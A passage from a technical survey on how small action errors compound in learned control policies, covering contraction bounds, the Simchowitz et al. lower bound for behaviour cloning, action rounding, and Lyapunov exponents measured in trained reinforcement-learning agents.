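for some α above zero. If M is the identity matrix, this says that no tiny difference shrinks more slowly than exp(−αt). The condition depends on the signs in J, so a correction counts as a correction. The drift is at most √(m̄/m)·Ku·δ/α for all time. In the earlier example, Grönwall's inequality allowed a drift of 29.5 after five seconds. If that loop contracts at α = 1 per second in ordinary distance, the drift never exceeds 0.2.

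For Gaussian actuator noise, Tsukamoto and colleagues prove a bound on the mean squared distance between runs that also levels off with time. In the strong controller's loop, independent Gaussian deviations with a standard deviation of 0.01 give a drift with a standard deviation of about 0.0115. The bound limits the chance of a large drift at any given moment, but the chance of one occurring at some point in the run still rises with the horizon.

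### A loop that stretches before it shrinks

Consider a closed loop with two coordinates:

x₁(t+1) = 0.9x₁(t) + x₂(t)

x₂(t+1) = 0.9x₂(t)

Its matrix has rows (0.9, 1) and (0, 0.9). Both eigenvalues are 0.9, so every difference between two runs eventually fades, but it may grow first. A difference of 1 in x₂ produces a difference of 3.9 in x₁ after nine steps.

The matrix's spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, is about 1.53. This is also the loop's Lipschitz constant, so the Lipschitz bound after 100 steps is 5 × 10¹⁸ times the deviation δ.

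Now rescale the second coordinate, as in the earlier example in metres, this time by a factor of 20. With z₂ = 20x₂, the loop becomes

x₁(t+1) = 0.9x₁(t) + 0.05z₂(t)

z₂(t+1) = 0.9z₂(t)

One step now multiplies any distance by at most 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95, so the loop contracts. The corresponding metric M is diagonal with entries 1 and 400. Its condition number is 400, which has a square root of 20, so the drift is at most 20δ/(1 − 0.95) = 400δ.

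For comparison, the true worst-case drift is at most 110δ. A deviation from k steps ago has been multiplied by the k-th power of the matrix, which has 0.9^k on the diagonal and k·0.9^(k−1) in the corner, so it adds at most δ times the sum of these two numbers to the drift. Summing over all k gives 10δ + 100δ. A constant deviation of δ in x₂ comes close to this limit, pushing x₂ to 10δ and x₁ to 100δ.

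| How we bound the drift | Result |
|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant 1.53, after 100 steps | 5 × 10¹⁸ δ |
| Second coordinate times 20, rate 0.95 | 400δ |
| Second coordinate times 10.5, exact rate 0.949 | 205δ |
| Sum over powers of the matrix | 110δ |
| Actual drift under a constant deviation in x₂ | about 100δ |

The contraction bound is therefore within a factor of four of the true value, while the Lipschitz bound is too loose to be useful. The sum over powers is tighter still, but it requires the loop to be the same linear map at every step, whereas contraction allows the Jacobian to vary from state to state.

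Errors in the second coordinate shrink on their own, but what remains feeds into the first, as a velocity error feeds into position. Tsukamoto and colleagues show that when one contracting system feeds another, the combined system still contracts if the connection between them is bounded. The errors still build on one another, however. Here x₂ accumulates up to 10δ, and x₁ accumulates about ten times that.

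### Walking and other periodic motion

A walking robot that repeats its gait indefinitely cannot have a contracting closed loop if its policy depends only on the current state and the state includes no clock. Tsukamoto and colleagues note that if a contracting system's rules do not change with time, all its runs converge to a single resting point. Two runs on a repeating cycle that differ only in timing never converge, because one always trails the other.

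In a toy model of a gait, the state is a point that moves around a circle of radius 1, advancing 0.1 radians per step. If the point leaves the circle, each step halves the error in its radius, but nothing corrects its angle. Suppose action errors add 0.01 to both the radius and the angle at every step. The radius settles at 1.02, just as the strong controller's drift settles at 0.02, while the angle error grows by 0.01 radians per step. After 100 steps the disturbed point is one radian ahead of the undisturbed point, almost a full radius away. After 314 steps the two are on opposite sides of the circle, and after 628 they are almost together again.

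At the same time step, the two gaits are as far apart as the cycle allows, but both are sound. Orbital stability measures the distance from the state to the whole cycle, the closed curve that the motion traces, and requires this distance to shrink to zero. Errors that push the state off the cycle die out, while errors along it persist and add up in proportion to the horizon, as in the case L = 1.

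*Transverse Contraction Criteria for Existence, Stability, and Robustness of a Limit Cycle* (2012) adapts contraction to limit cycles, which are isolated repeating paths. Transverse contraction requires only displacements across the direction of motion to shrink. The paper extends earlier results by Borg and by Hartman and Olech, who measured distance with a fixed metric.

Contraction analysis is especially useful when actions are slightly wrong. A Lyapunov function for a gait is usually built around a cycle whose position is already known, but uncertainty in the dynamics moves the cycle. In the toy gait, the offset moved it from radius 1 to radius 1.02. A contraction condition doesn't depend on the cycle's position, so it can hold for both the original loop and the disturbed one.

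Whether drift along the cycle matters depends on the task. A robot crossing an empty floor can be half a step late without harm, but a robot on stepping stones has to put its foot down in the right place, and a juggling robot has to move its hand at the right time. In the last two tasks, the policy needs a timing reference, such as a clock or the position of the next stone, so that it can also correct errors along the cycle.

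A shift in timing and a fall can both produce a large distance between states, so either could explain the separation of Young and Pugeault's walking runs. The spread in the runs' total rewards suggests that they differed in more than timing, because a shift in timing alone would hardly change the reward for walking.

### Checking the conditions for a neural policy

A suitable metric is routine to compute for a linear loop but harder to find for a nonlinear one, because the condition has to hold at every state in a region, which means infinitely many matrix inequalities. Sometimes the metric comes from the physics of the system. For a robot arm under a tracking controller built from its equations of motion, Tsukamoto and colleagues show that the inertia matrix works as the metric for velocities, and the positions then converge because of the one-way connection described above.

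Otherwise a computer has to search for a metric. One method searches over polynomials, but the size of the problem grows exponentially with the number of variables. Another chooses the metric that minimises the bound on long-run drift, because the choice of metric greatly affects that bound. *Stability of discrete-time feed-forward neural networks in NARX configuration* (2020) gets its metric from a standard equation of linear control theory, AᵀPA − P = −I. Solving this equation for our matrix A proves that the loop is stable, but gives a drift bound of about 5,200δ, compared with 400δ for the simple rescaling.

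The NARX paper derives a condition on a neural network's weights that guarantees incremental input-to-state stability. An engineer can check this condition once, without simulating anything. However, the network is a model of the plant that predicts future outputs from past inputs and outputs, so the result does not cover a policy that acts on the real plant. A condition for a policy has to combine the policy network with the dynamics, so it is only as reliable as the dynamics model.

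Neural networks can also represent the certificate. Tsukamoto and colleagues describe neural contraction metrics, which are networks trained to output M(x) quickly enough for real-time control. They treat the network's error as an additional disturbance, so the guarantee still holds, but with a wider tube. *Formally Verified Neural Lyapunov Function for Incremental Input-to-State Stability of Unknown Systems* (2025) uses a network as the Lyapunov function for pairs of states.

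Testing such a network at sample states doesn't prove that the condition holds between them. A proof also needs a bound on how fast the condition can change from one sample to the next, and a grid of samples quickly becomes too large as coordinates are added. With ten values per coordinate, a grid over a state with 12 coordinates has 10¹² points. Many policies also have kinks, where the Jacobian does not exist. Davydov and Bullo note that contraction has an equivalent test that uses the vector field, the rate of change at each state, instead of its derivatives.

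Most of these certificates are local, meaning that the Lyapunov function is verified assuming the system's states stay in a given set forever. *Convex Equilibrium-Free Stability and Performance Analysis of Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems* (2024) derives incremental stability from a condition on a convex set, which contains the straight line between any two of its states.

A local certificate bounds the drift only while both runs stay in the checked region, but we can use the same bound to show that the disturbed run stays there. Suppose the whole tube around the undisturbed run lies inside the region. If the disturbed state is in the tube at one step, the contraction condition applies, and the next state is also in the tube. Since the disturbed run starts in the tube, it never leaves. For the matrix example with δ = 0.001, the region has to extend at least 0.4 beyond the undisturbed run in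 every direction. Planners use the same construction to keep a robot clear of obstacles.

Local certificates therefore limit how large the deviations may be. Al Makdah and colleagues study a ball of radius r around the origin, and their theorem requires

Lu·(Lπ·ζ + ε) ≤ (1 − ρ)·r

Here ζ is the largest sensor error, Lπ is a bound on the learned policy's Lipschitz constant, ε is the largest difference between the learned policy and the expert anywhere in the ball, and ρ is the rate at which the expert's loop settles. The bracket is the largest action deviation. Dividing the condition by 1 − ρ shows that the long-run drift has to fit inside the ball. With ρ = 0.9, Lu = 1 and r = 1, the theorem's guarantee covers action deviations only up to 0.1.

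Lowering a policy's Lipschitz constant, Lπ, reduces the effect of sensor errors but increases the difference from the expert. In a simulated vehicle-tracking task, the expert had a Lipschitz constant of 0.51. A policy with a limit of 1 reproduced the expert exactly, and both the policy and the expert tracked worse when the sensors were noisy. A policy with a limit of 0.1 was almost unaffected by the noise, but it tracked poorly even with perfect sensors because it could not respond strongly enough. Making a policy less sensitive therefore does not by itself make the closed loop absorb more error.

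## Can a policy that closely copies a stable controller still diverge?

Simchowitz and colleagues proved that a learned policy can closely match a stabilising expert on the training data and still produce errors that grow exponentially with the horizon. In their main result, this happens even though the dynamics and the expert are smooth and deterministic, and the plant is exponentially stable, in the incremental sense of the previous section, both without control and under the expert's control.

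The learner in this setting receives only recorded demonstrations. It does not know the dynamics, cannot try out actions, and cannot ask the expert what to do in a new state.

### Two systems with identical demonstrations

The proof centers on two linear systems, each with two state coordinates and two action coordinates. System i follows x(t+1) = Aᵢx(t) + u(t), and its expert uses u = Kᵢx. The matrices depend on a number μ between 0 and 1/2, with c = 3μ/2. The last column gives the matrix rows for μ = 1/4, the value used in the proof.

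| Matrix | First row | Second row | Rows for μ = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ | (1 + μ, c) | (−c, 1 − 2μ) | (1.25, 0.375), (−0.375, 0.5) |
| K₁ | (−1 − μ, −c) | (c, 0) | (−1.25, −0.375), (0.375, 0) |
| A₂ | (−1 + μ/4, c) | (0, 1 − 2μ) | (−0.9375, 0.375), (0, 0.5) |
| K₂ | (1 − μ/4, −c) | (0, 0) | (0.9375, −0.375), (0, 0) |

Both plants are stable without control. The eigenvalues of A₁ are both 0.875, and those of A₂ are −0.9375 and 0.5. Under its own expert, each plant has the same closed-loop matrix, with rows (0, 0) and (0, 0.5), so the expert removes any error in x₁ in one step and halves x₂ at each step.

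If the experts are swapped, system 1 under K₂ multiplies x₁ by 1.25 + 0.9375 = 2.1875 at every step, and system 2 under K₁ multiplies it by −2.1875. Without control, an error in x₁ tends to keep its sign in system 1, so the right correction pushes against the error. System 2 flips the sign of x₁ at each step, so the right correction pushes in the direction of the current x₁. Each expert's correction therefore makes the error worse in the other system.

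The learner cannot tell from the demonstrations which system it is in, because the recorded states and actions are the same in both. Every demonstration in this part of the state space starts with x₁ = 0, and x₁ stays at zero throughout. For example, from (0, 1), both experts take the action (−0.375, 0), and the state moves to (0, 0.5), then (0, 0.25), and so on.

### One error, step by step

A linear policy that matches the demonstrations must have the rows (a, −0.375) and (b, 0), where the demonstrations do not determine a or b. At each step, this policy multiplies x₁ by 1.25 + a on system 1 and by a − 0.9375 on system 2. These factors differ by 2.1875 for every value of a. A stable loop needs a factor between −1 and 1, so two stable factors would differ by less than 2, and at least one of the loops must be unstable. Setting a = −0.156 minimizes the larger magnitude of the two factors,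 but both loops are still unstable, with factors of 1.094 and −1.094.

Suppose system 1 is the real one and something has moved the state to (0.01, 0). The table shows how the size of x₁ changes under five policies.

| Step | Own expert K₁ | No control | Copy with a = 0 | Copy with a = −0.156 | Other expert K₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 0.0109 | 0.0219 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.0142 | 0.0156 | 0.0120 | 0.0479 |
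| 5 | 0 | 0.0161 | 0.0305 | 0.0157 | 0.501 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.0139 | 0.0931 | 0.0245 | 25.1 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.0066 | 0.867 | 0.0600 | 62,900 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.0003 | 701 | 0.883 | 10¹⁵ |

Neither the copy with a = 0 nor the policy that never acts responds to x₁, yet only the copy diverges. Without control, a positive x₁ drives x₂ negative, and the negative x₂ then pulls x₁ back down. The expert's −0.375x₂ term cancels that pull, but the expert remains stable because it also corrects x₁ directly, with −1.25x₁. The demonstrations include the cancellation but never the correction, so a faithful copy removes the plant's own restoring effect without replacing it.

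A policy that never acts would be safe in both systems, but it imitates the expert poorly. At (0, 1) the expert's action is −0.375 and this policy's is 0, so its error is large even on the training data.

The copy diverges even though the expert's loop is stable, because the stability bound holds only if action deviations are small in the drifted states. At (x₁, 0), the expert's first action is −1.25x₁ and the copy's is 0, so the deviation grows exponentially along with the drift, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

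### The lower bound

Because the demonstrations contain no noise, a learner could recover a linear policy exactly, and an exact copy that starts with x₁ = 0 would keep x₁ at 0. The full proof therefore needs a source of small errors. To supply one, it places half of the starting states in a separate region, where the expert's action is an unknown curved function of the state. If the learner's action there is exactly right, the next state is the origin. Any error in the action makes x₁ nonzero at the next step, and the two-system example then applies.

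With n demonstrations, a learner can estimate the curved function to within about ε = n^(−s/k), where k is the number of variables the function depends on and s is the number of its derivatives with a known bound. For k = 4 and s = 2, 10,000 demonstrations give an ε of 0.01.

The theorem concerns policies that Simchowitz and colleagues call simple. A simple policy depends only on the current state, its average action has Lipschitz constant L and second derivatives of at most M, and any randomness has the same distribution in every state. Smooth deterministic networks qualify, and so do Gaussian policies with a fixed covariance. The theorem has two parts:

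- Some algorithm keeps the expected action error on the expert's states, summed over the horizon, below C₁·ε.
- For every algorithm that returns simple policies, the family contains a system in which the expected extra cost over H steps is at least C₂·min(1.05^H·ε, 1/(ML²)).

C₁ and C₂ depend only on k and s. The factor 1.05^H is about 131 when H = 100 steps and about 17,000 when H = 200. For k = 4 and s = 2, the error falls like 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so offsetting a factor of 131 takes about 17,300 times as many demonstrations.

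The second term in the minimum caps the error the theorem can guarantee. The cap is 1/8 for L = M = 2 and 1/1000 for L = M = 10, so the guarantee is much weaker for steep policies than for gently varying ones. The theorem also gives no values for C₁ and C₂ and establishes only that the family contains a hard system, so it cannot predict the error of a particular robot.

The result restricts the policy and not the training method, so it covers both behaviour cloning, which fits the expert's actions by supervised learning, and inverse reinforcement learning without further interaction. It also covers offline reinforcement learning with a known reward, because one cost function works for the whole family. In a companion theorem, the expert's cost is exactly zero, while the learned policy incurs a cost of the order above with a probability that does not shrink as the horizon grows.

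### When the lower bound lapses

A learner that knows the dynamics can avoid the problem by considering only policies that stabilise them. In the example, it would choose a = −1.25 for system 1 and a = 0.9375 for system 2. Simchowitz and colleagues note that this search may be computationally inefficient in general.

Further interaction also helps. If the learner can take over the plant at (0.01, 0) and apply zero action for one step, x₁ becomes 0.0125 in system 1 and −0.0094 in system 2. Asking the expert works just as well, since its first action there is −0.0125 in system 1 and 0.0094 in system 2. The standard method DAgger automates such questions. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes it as running the learned policy, asking the expert for the correct action in the states the policy visited, adding the answers to the training data and retraining.

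A learner without either kind of information can still hedge, provided that its policy is not simple. Take a one-dimensional plant x(t+1) = ±1.2x(t) + u(t) with an unknown sign, starting at 0.01. Any smooth deterministic policy is roughly linear near zero, with some slope, and one of the two signs then makes the loop unstable. Simchowitz and colleagues describe several policies that escape:

- **Alternating.** The policy uses u = −1.2x at odd steps and u = 1.2x at even steps. One of the first two actions sends the state to zero, and the state never exceeds 0.024.
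- **Remembering.** The policy infers the plant's multiplier from the first transition and cancels it from then on.
- **Randomising.** The policy picks 1.2x or −1.2x with equal probability. Each step has an even chance of reaching zero, and otherwise it multiplies the state by 2.4 in size.
- **Jumping.** The policy switches between 1.2x and −1.2x depending on which of many nested intervals contains x. The intervals shrink towards zero, so the policy changes abruptly there.

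After ten steps, the randomising policy has a 1 in 1,024 chance of not having reached zero, and in that case the state has grown to about 63. Another theorem in the paper suggests that such rare failures are hard to avoid entirely. It allows the randomness to vary with the state, under a mild condition that keeps the actions from concentrating too tightly around their average. The error it guarantees grows exponentially, but only up to a ceiling of ε raised to a power below 1. If that power were 0.8, an ε of 0.0001 would give a ceiling of about 0.0006. The theorem is also weaker because its cost measure gives extra weight to rare large errors.

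None of these hedges works in general if the plant is unstable without control. For such plants stabilised by an expert, the paper proves a lower bound of order min(2^H·ε, 1) for every learning algorithm that works from demonstrations alone. The bound holds even for policies with memory, any kind of randomness and abrupt jumps. The factor 2^H exceeds a million at a horizon of 20 steps. The proof requires a state with enough dimensions, at least 43 for a horizon of 100 steps. Hedging can still work in a one-dimensional plant like the one above.

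Demonstrations that are sufficiently spread out remove the problem for both stable and unstable plants. If the probability density of the expert's states varies smoothly and little of the probability lies near the edge of the region they cover, then a smooth policy with a small average error on the data must also have a small error in a ball around most of the states the expert visits. By the tube argument of the previous section, this is enough to control the drift. For example, if the expert's loop is exponentially stable with C = 2 and ρ = 0.9, a learned policy whose actions deviate by at most 0.005 stays within 0.1 of the expert's run.

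Simchowitz and colleagues use this argument to prove that behaviour cloning on such data has an execution error that grows only linearly with the horizon, but the constants are large. With four state variables, C = 2, ρ = 0.9, and policies whose values and second derivatives are at most 1, the bound over 100 steps is about 26 million times the error on the data. The exponential factor 1.05^H takes about 350 steps to become that large.

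The theorem also assumes that the learned policy is both smooth and accurate on the data. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) makes similar assumptions in its proofs and notes that a learner with both properties may not exist in general.

### The experiment

Simchowitz and colleagues tested the construction with neural networks on a four-dimensional version of system 1. They set μ to 1/8 to make the instability milder and longer runs easier to compare. At this value, the copy that ignores x₁ multiplies an error by 1.125 per step, so the error grows about 43-fold over 32 steps.

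Each learner trained on 8,192 demonstrations, with five training seeds per method. The researchers ran the policies for up to 32 steps from 16 starting states and recorded the largest error in x₁, which the expert keeps at zero. They compared plain behaviour cloning with Diffusion Policy, which produces an action by gradually removing noise from a random sample and can therefore represent randomness that changes with the state. Diffusion Policy either chose one action at a time or executed chunks of four or eight actions. One further baseline applied random actions and another applied none.

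Plain behaviour cloning did worst, and its error compounded. Diffusion Policy did better, and chunking improved it further. Random actions and no control both had larger errors at first, but these errors did not accumulate, and both finished with lower error than every learned policy. This shows that feedback from the learned policies caused the divergence, because the plant alone would have absorbed the errors. The score measures only x₁, so this result doesn't mean that random actions imitate the expert well.

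During training, behaviour cloning's error on held-out expert data kept falling while its error in closed-loop runs rose. Choosing the network with the lowest validation error would therefore have meant choosing one of the worst controllers. The runs were short and the system was designed to be difficult, so the experiment confirms the mechanism but does not show how often it occurs in practice.

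### Why discrete actions are safer

Earlier imitation learning theory was more optimistic, largely because it assumed that the learner could often reproduce the expert's action exactly. Suppose an agent chooses from a finite set of actions, as in chess or writing text one word at a time, and in the states the expert visits, it picks a different action from the expert with probability ε at each step. Until its first mistake, the agent is in exactly the state the expert would be in, so there is no drift to amplify.

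Suppose also that each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. The chance that the first mistake happens at step t is at most ε, and that mistake can reduce the reward by at most 1 on each of the remaining T − t + 1 steps. Summing over all steps gives an expected loss of at most εT(T + 1)/2. For 100 steps and ε = 0.0001, this is about 0.5 out of a possible 100. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) gives the bound as T²ε and credits it to Ross and Bagnell (2010).

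The bound holds for any dynamics, including an unstable plant. It allows a single wrong action to ruin the rest of the episode and limits only how often wrong actions occur.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) improved the dependence on the horizon by training with the log-loss, which penalises a policy for giving the expert's action a low probability. According to Cao and Xie, the agent then loses return of order H·log|Π|/n when the expert is deterministic, where |Π| is the number of candidate policies. The largest possible return is H, so the fraction lost doesn't depend on the horizon.

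Neither argument works for continuous actions, because the learner almost never reproduces the expert's action exactly. Simchowitz and colleagues prove this for 1-Lipschitz functions from [0, 1] to the real numbers. A learner can estimate such a function from n noiseless samples with an error of order 1/n, but in the worst case its estimate at a new point differs from the true value with probability 1.

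In the proof, the unknown function is a sum of cosine waves with random weights, and there are more waves than samples. After n samples, some combination of the weights is still undetermined and has a continuous distribution. So the function's value at almost any new point also has a continuous distribution, and any guess is correct with probability zero.

Total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to the same event, has the same defect. For two deterministic policies in the same state, it is 0 if their actions are identical and 1 otherwise. An action of 0.7001 instead of 0.7 counts as a complete failure, so the discrete argument puts the first mistake at step 1 and gives no useful bound.

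### Rounding the actions

If the expert's actions are rounded, the policy can match the rounded actions exactly, but the robot then executes those instead of the expert's original actions. Simchowitz and colleagues warn that the rounding error can also compound exponentially. Cao and Xie give conditions under which it doesn't.

For experts whose rounded actions remain random, the analysis assumes stable dynamics and a policy that is smooth in probability, meaning that the total variation distance between its action distributions in two states is at most a constant times the distance between the states. An agent that has drifted slightly then usually picks the same rounded action as it would have on the expert's path. With a rounding error of ε_q, the drift is of order ε_q, so the chance of a different choice at any step is also of order ε_q. Each different choice can add up to H to the loss,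 so over H steps the total loss from rounding is of order H²·ε_q, on top of the error from having finitely many demonstrations.

For example, rounding each action to one of 256 evenly spaced values between −1 and 1 gives an error of at most 0.004. Over 100 steps, H²·ε_q is then about 39, ignoring constants, while the maximum possible return is 100. Cao and Xie also prove that no algorithm in a broad class can guarantee a loss below the order of H·ε_q, which is about 0.4 here.

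A deterministic policy cannot be smooth in this sense unless its action stays constant between neighbouring states. Cao and Xie therefore use a relaxed condition that ignores action differences below a small threshold. Plain binning can satisfy it, and the H² term disappears if the expert's Lipschitz constant is small enough. With the exponential form of stability, the constant must be below (1 − ρ)/C, or 0.05 for C = 2 and ρ = 0.9. This is demanding because their stability assumption applies to the whole difference between the two runs' actions, including the policy's ordinary response to drift, so that response must be too weak to sustain the drift.

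Their framework also gives a bound without rounding, which does not contradict the exponential result. If the dynamics are stable and the learned policy is smooth in probability, the loss is at most of order H times the training error. A Gaussian policy with a fixed covariance satisfies the smoothness condition and is also simple in the sense of the lower bound. But its noise counts as training error, and reducing the noise increases the constant in the smoothness condition in the same proportion as it shrinks that error. The noise level cancels, so for a deterministic expert the bound grows like H² however little noise the policy has. Over long horizons this exceeds H, the most any policy can lose, so the bound gives no information.

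Cao and Xie also propose a method that doesn't need a smooth policy. The learner fits a model of the dynamics, runs its policy in the model from the real starting state, and then executes the resulting actions on the real system without observing the state again. This reduces the rounding loss to the order of H·ε_q. The method works because the plant is stable and damps the errors without feedback. But the learner needs a model that is accurate over the whole horizon, which Cao and Xie acknowledge can be hard to learn.

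Learned codebooks can fail even when the system is stable and the expert is deterministic and Lipschitz. Cao and Xie construct such a case, with a codebook whose average rounding error along the expert's trajectories is of order ε_q. The rounded policy loses a fixed fraction of the return, however small ε_q is and however much data the learner has. With Gaussian noise in the dynamics, the fraction lost is of order 1/|log ε_q|, so reducing the rounding error from 0.01 to 0.0001 only halves it.

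## What happens to small errors when the closed loop is chaotic?

The unstable loops so far send the state further and further away. A loop can also magnify small differences exponentially while its state stays within fixed limits, and such a loop is chaotic. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, use an example with a single number as its state:

x(t+1) = (1 − x(t))·u(t), with the policy u(t) = θ·x(t)

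With θ = 4, a state between 0 and 1 stays in that range. We start one run at 0.9 and another at 0.9001, and add no further errors.

| Step | Run from 0.9 | Run from 0.9001 | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9000 | 0.9001 | 0.0001 |
| 3 | 0.2890 | 0.2902 | 0.0012 |
| 6 | 0.9708 | 0.9743 | 0.0035 |
| 8 | 0.4020 | 0.3605 | 0.041 |
| 10 | 0.1478 | 0.2870 | 0.139 |
| 13 | 0.0002 | 0.9645 | 0.964 |

After 13 steps the two runs are almost as far apart as they can get. From then on the drift rises and falls irregularly, and knowing one run no longer helps predict the other.

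The loop factor here depends on the state, with magnitude 4 near x = 0 and x = 1, and 0 at x = 0.5. The Lipschitz constant is therefore 4, which bounds the drift at about 105 after ten steps, even though the state never exceeds 1. A useful estimate needs the average growth rate instead of the worst case.

### Lyapunov exponents

Write d(t) for the distance between two runs after t steps. The maximal Lyapunov exponent is

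λ = lim (t → ∞) lim (d(0) → 0) of (1/t)·ln(d(t)/d(0))

A tiny difference changes roughly as exp(λt), so it grows if λ is positive and shrinks if λ is negative. In the toy plant, λ is ln 0.5 = −0.69 with the strong controller and ln 1.05 = 0.049 with the weak one. For the chaotic loop with θ = 4, λ is the average logarithm of the loop factor along a typical run, which is ln 2 = 0.69, so tiny differences double at each step on average.

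A loop whose state is made of N numbers has N Lyapunov exponents. The loop stretches a tiny ball of starting states in some directions and squeezes it in others, turning it into an ellipsoid. Each exponent is the growth rate of one axis. The maximal exponent belongs to the fastest-growing axis, and the sum of all the exponents is the growth rate of the ellipsoid's volume. Young and Pugeault classify a loop as stable if the maximal exponent is negative, chaotic if the maximal exponent is positive and the sum is negative, and unstable if both are positive.

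The signs of the maximal exponent and of the sum of the exponents can misclassify a loop, so before calling it chaotic we also have to check that its states stay bounded. A linear loop that multiplies one coordinate by 1.05 and another by 0.5 has a maximal exponent of 0.049 and a sum of −0.64, so it would be classified as chaotic, but its drift grows without limit. The loop with θ = 4 has a single, positive exponent, so it would be classified as unstable, although its state stays between 0 and 1.

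### Estimating the exponent in a simulation

A simulation can't take either limit in the definition. Suppose the true exponent is 0.16 per step, the initial difference is 0.0001 and two runs can be at most 1 apart. The difference reaches 1 after about 58 steps and then stops growing. Dividing the natural logarithm of its total growth by 1,000 steps gives an exponent of 0.009, about a seventeenth of the true value.

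The standard remedy, which Benettin and colleagues published in 1980, is to keep shrinking the difference before it saturates:

1. Start a second run 0.0001 away from the first.
2. Advance both runs by ten steps and record the logarithm of the factor by which their distance changed.
3. Move the second run back to a distance of 0.0001, in the direction in which it had drifted.
4. Repeat many times, then divide the sum of the logarithms by the total number of steps.

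To estimate all N exponents, the procedure tracks N small differences, one for each state dimension. These would all turn towards the fastest-growing direction if left alone, so the procedure makes them perpendicular again at each rescaling. The second difference then measures the growth outside the fastest direction, and so on. Young and Pugeault ran 1,000 steps from each of 20 starting states, with the distances and intervals above. Their estimates had settled after 100 rescalings.

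An agent whose episode ends after K steps has only a finite-time exponent, the average growth rate over those K steps. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) makes the same point about neural networks, whose signals pass through a fixed number of layers.

### Precision buys little time

The exponent determines how long a small difference stays small. If a difference d grows like d·exp(λT), it reaches a tolerance D after

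T = ln(D/d)/λ

steps. With λ = 0.05 per step, d = 0.0001 and D = 0.1, T is about 138. A tenfold smaller d adds ln(10)/0.05, or about 46 steps, and each further factor of ten adds another 46.

Action deviations recur at every step, which shortens the horizon but does not change this pattern. If every step adds a new deviation δ in the worst direction, the geometric sum gives

T = ln(1 + D·(exp(λ) − 1)/δ)/λ

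The drift reaches 0.1 after 79 steps when δ = 0.0001 and after 125 steps when δ = 0.00001. Doubling the horizon from 79 steps to 158 would require every action to be about 53 times as precise. A tighter bound on the action error therefore extends the predictable horizon only logarithmically.

No realistic improvement in precision prevents this. Computers usually store numbers to about 16 significant digits, and at λ = 0.05 a rounding error of 10⁻¹⁶ reaches 0.1 after about 690 steps, while an episode in many simulated benchmarks lasts 1,000 steps.

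A small initial error can stay small for several Lyapunov times. The Lyapunov time is 1/λ, or 20 steps at λ = 0.05, and a difference grows only 2.7-fold over that time. An error of 0.0001 therefore takes almost seven Lyapunov times to reach 0.1. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz, 2026) describes the Lyapunov time as the horizon beyond which predictions become effectively meaningless, which is too pessimistic for an error this small.

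### Measurements of trained agents

In 2024, Young and Pugeault estimated the exponents of trained policies on seven simulated tasks: moving a point mass, balancing a pole on a cart, swinging the pole up before balancing it, making a two-legged walker stand, walk and run, and making a "cheetah" run. They trained three policies per task with each of three algorithms. SAC and TD3 learn directly from stored experience, while Dreamer V3 learns a model of the environment and trains its policy on the model's predictions. The baseline was a controller that took no actions.

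The passive controller had an exponent of zero on every task. SAC and TD3 had negative exponents on the point mass and the two pole tasks. On the walker and cheetah tasks, all three algorithms had a positive maximal exponent and a negative sum of exponents. A shift in timing along a gait can't explain the positive exponents, because such a shift grows linearly, which gives an exponent of zero.

Young and Pugeault attribute the difference between tasks to the rewards. The pole and point-mass tasks reward the agent for holding a fixed position, which determines the whole state, while a walking reward leaves much of the body's motion free. Rewards can't fully explain the difference, since Dreamer V3 had positive exponents even on the simple tasks. The walker and the cheetah also strike the ground with their feet, which is another source of divergence.

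The comparison with the passive controller shows that the trained policies cause the growth, but it can't show whether walking well requires that growth, because the passive robot doesn't walk. *GIFT* (Young and Pugeault, 2026) tested SAC and another algorithm, PPO, on the walker and on a simulated humanoid, with three seeds per combination and 100 starting states. All twelve combinations had positive exponents, from 0.008 to 0.206. After a second round of training that steered SAC's walking policies towards one good run, their exponent fell from 0.066 to 0.005 while their return barely changed, from 976 to 974, so they walked about as well with much less chaos.

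The table converts some exponents from both papers into horizons, treating them as rates per step. The returns are out of a possible 1,000.

| Agent and task | Exponent | Return | Steps for a 1,000-fold growth | Steps gained by a tenfold smaller error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer V3, balancing a pole (2024) | 0.025 | 979 | 277 | 92 |
| Dreamer V3, cheetah running (2024) | 0.034 | 738 | 205 | 68 |
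| Dreamer V3, walker walking (2024) | 0.161 | 949 | 43 | 14 |
| SAC, walker walking (2026) | 0.066 | 976 | 105 | 35 |
| SAC, humanoid walking (2026) | 0.192 | 920 | 36 | 12 |
| PPO, humanoid walking (2026) | 0.012 | 28 | 590 | 197 |

A low exponent does not necessarily mean a good policy. In the last row, PPO never learned to make the humanoid walk, and the exponent is presumably low because a robot that has already collapsed is hard to disturb further.

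Recurrent policies, which carry a memory from step to step, gave the opposite result. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained them on mazes and simple video games in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*. They nudged the joint state of the environment and the policy's memory, then followed the difference for 1,000 steps. The exponents were mostly negative for trained policies and positive for untrained networks with random weights.

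Two features of this experiment favour stability. Each policy had already adapted to a task it was repeating over many episodes, and every new episode resets the environment, which removes any difference in the physical state. The memory is not reset, so its convergence is more informative. Still, we can learn little from this result about a robot that has to keep its balance for 1,000 steps without a restart.

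### Why the return can become rough

Chaos also affects how the return changes when the policy changes. Suppose two runs start a small distance d apart, and the distance grows by a factor of exp(λ) per step. Rewards vary in proportion to the state, and the agent discounts them by a factor γ per step. As in Cho and Kim's result, the discount has to shrink rewards faster than the distance grows, so γ·exp(λ) must be below 1, or λ below −ln γ. The difference in return is then at most proportional to d.

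If λ is above −ln γ, the discounted reward gap grows until the runs are as far apart as they can get, after about T = ln(D/d)/λ steps. From then on the reward gap has a ceiling and the discount shrinks it. The remaining difference in return is of the order of

γ^T = (d/D)^α, where α = −ln γ / λ

A function is Hölder continuous with exponent α if a change of size d in its input changes its output by at most a constant times d^α. Lipschitz continuity is the case α = 1. Wang and colleagues prove that above the threshold the return is Hölder continuous with this α in both the starting state and the parameters of a deterministic policy.

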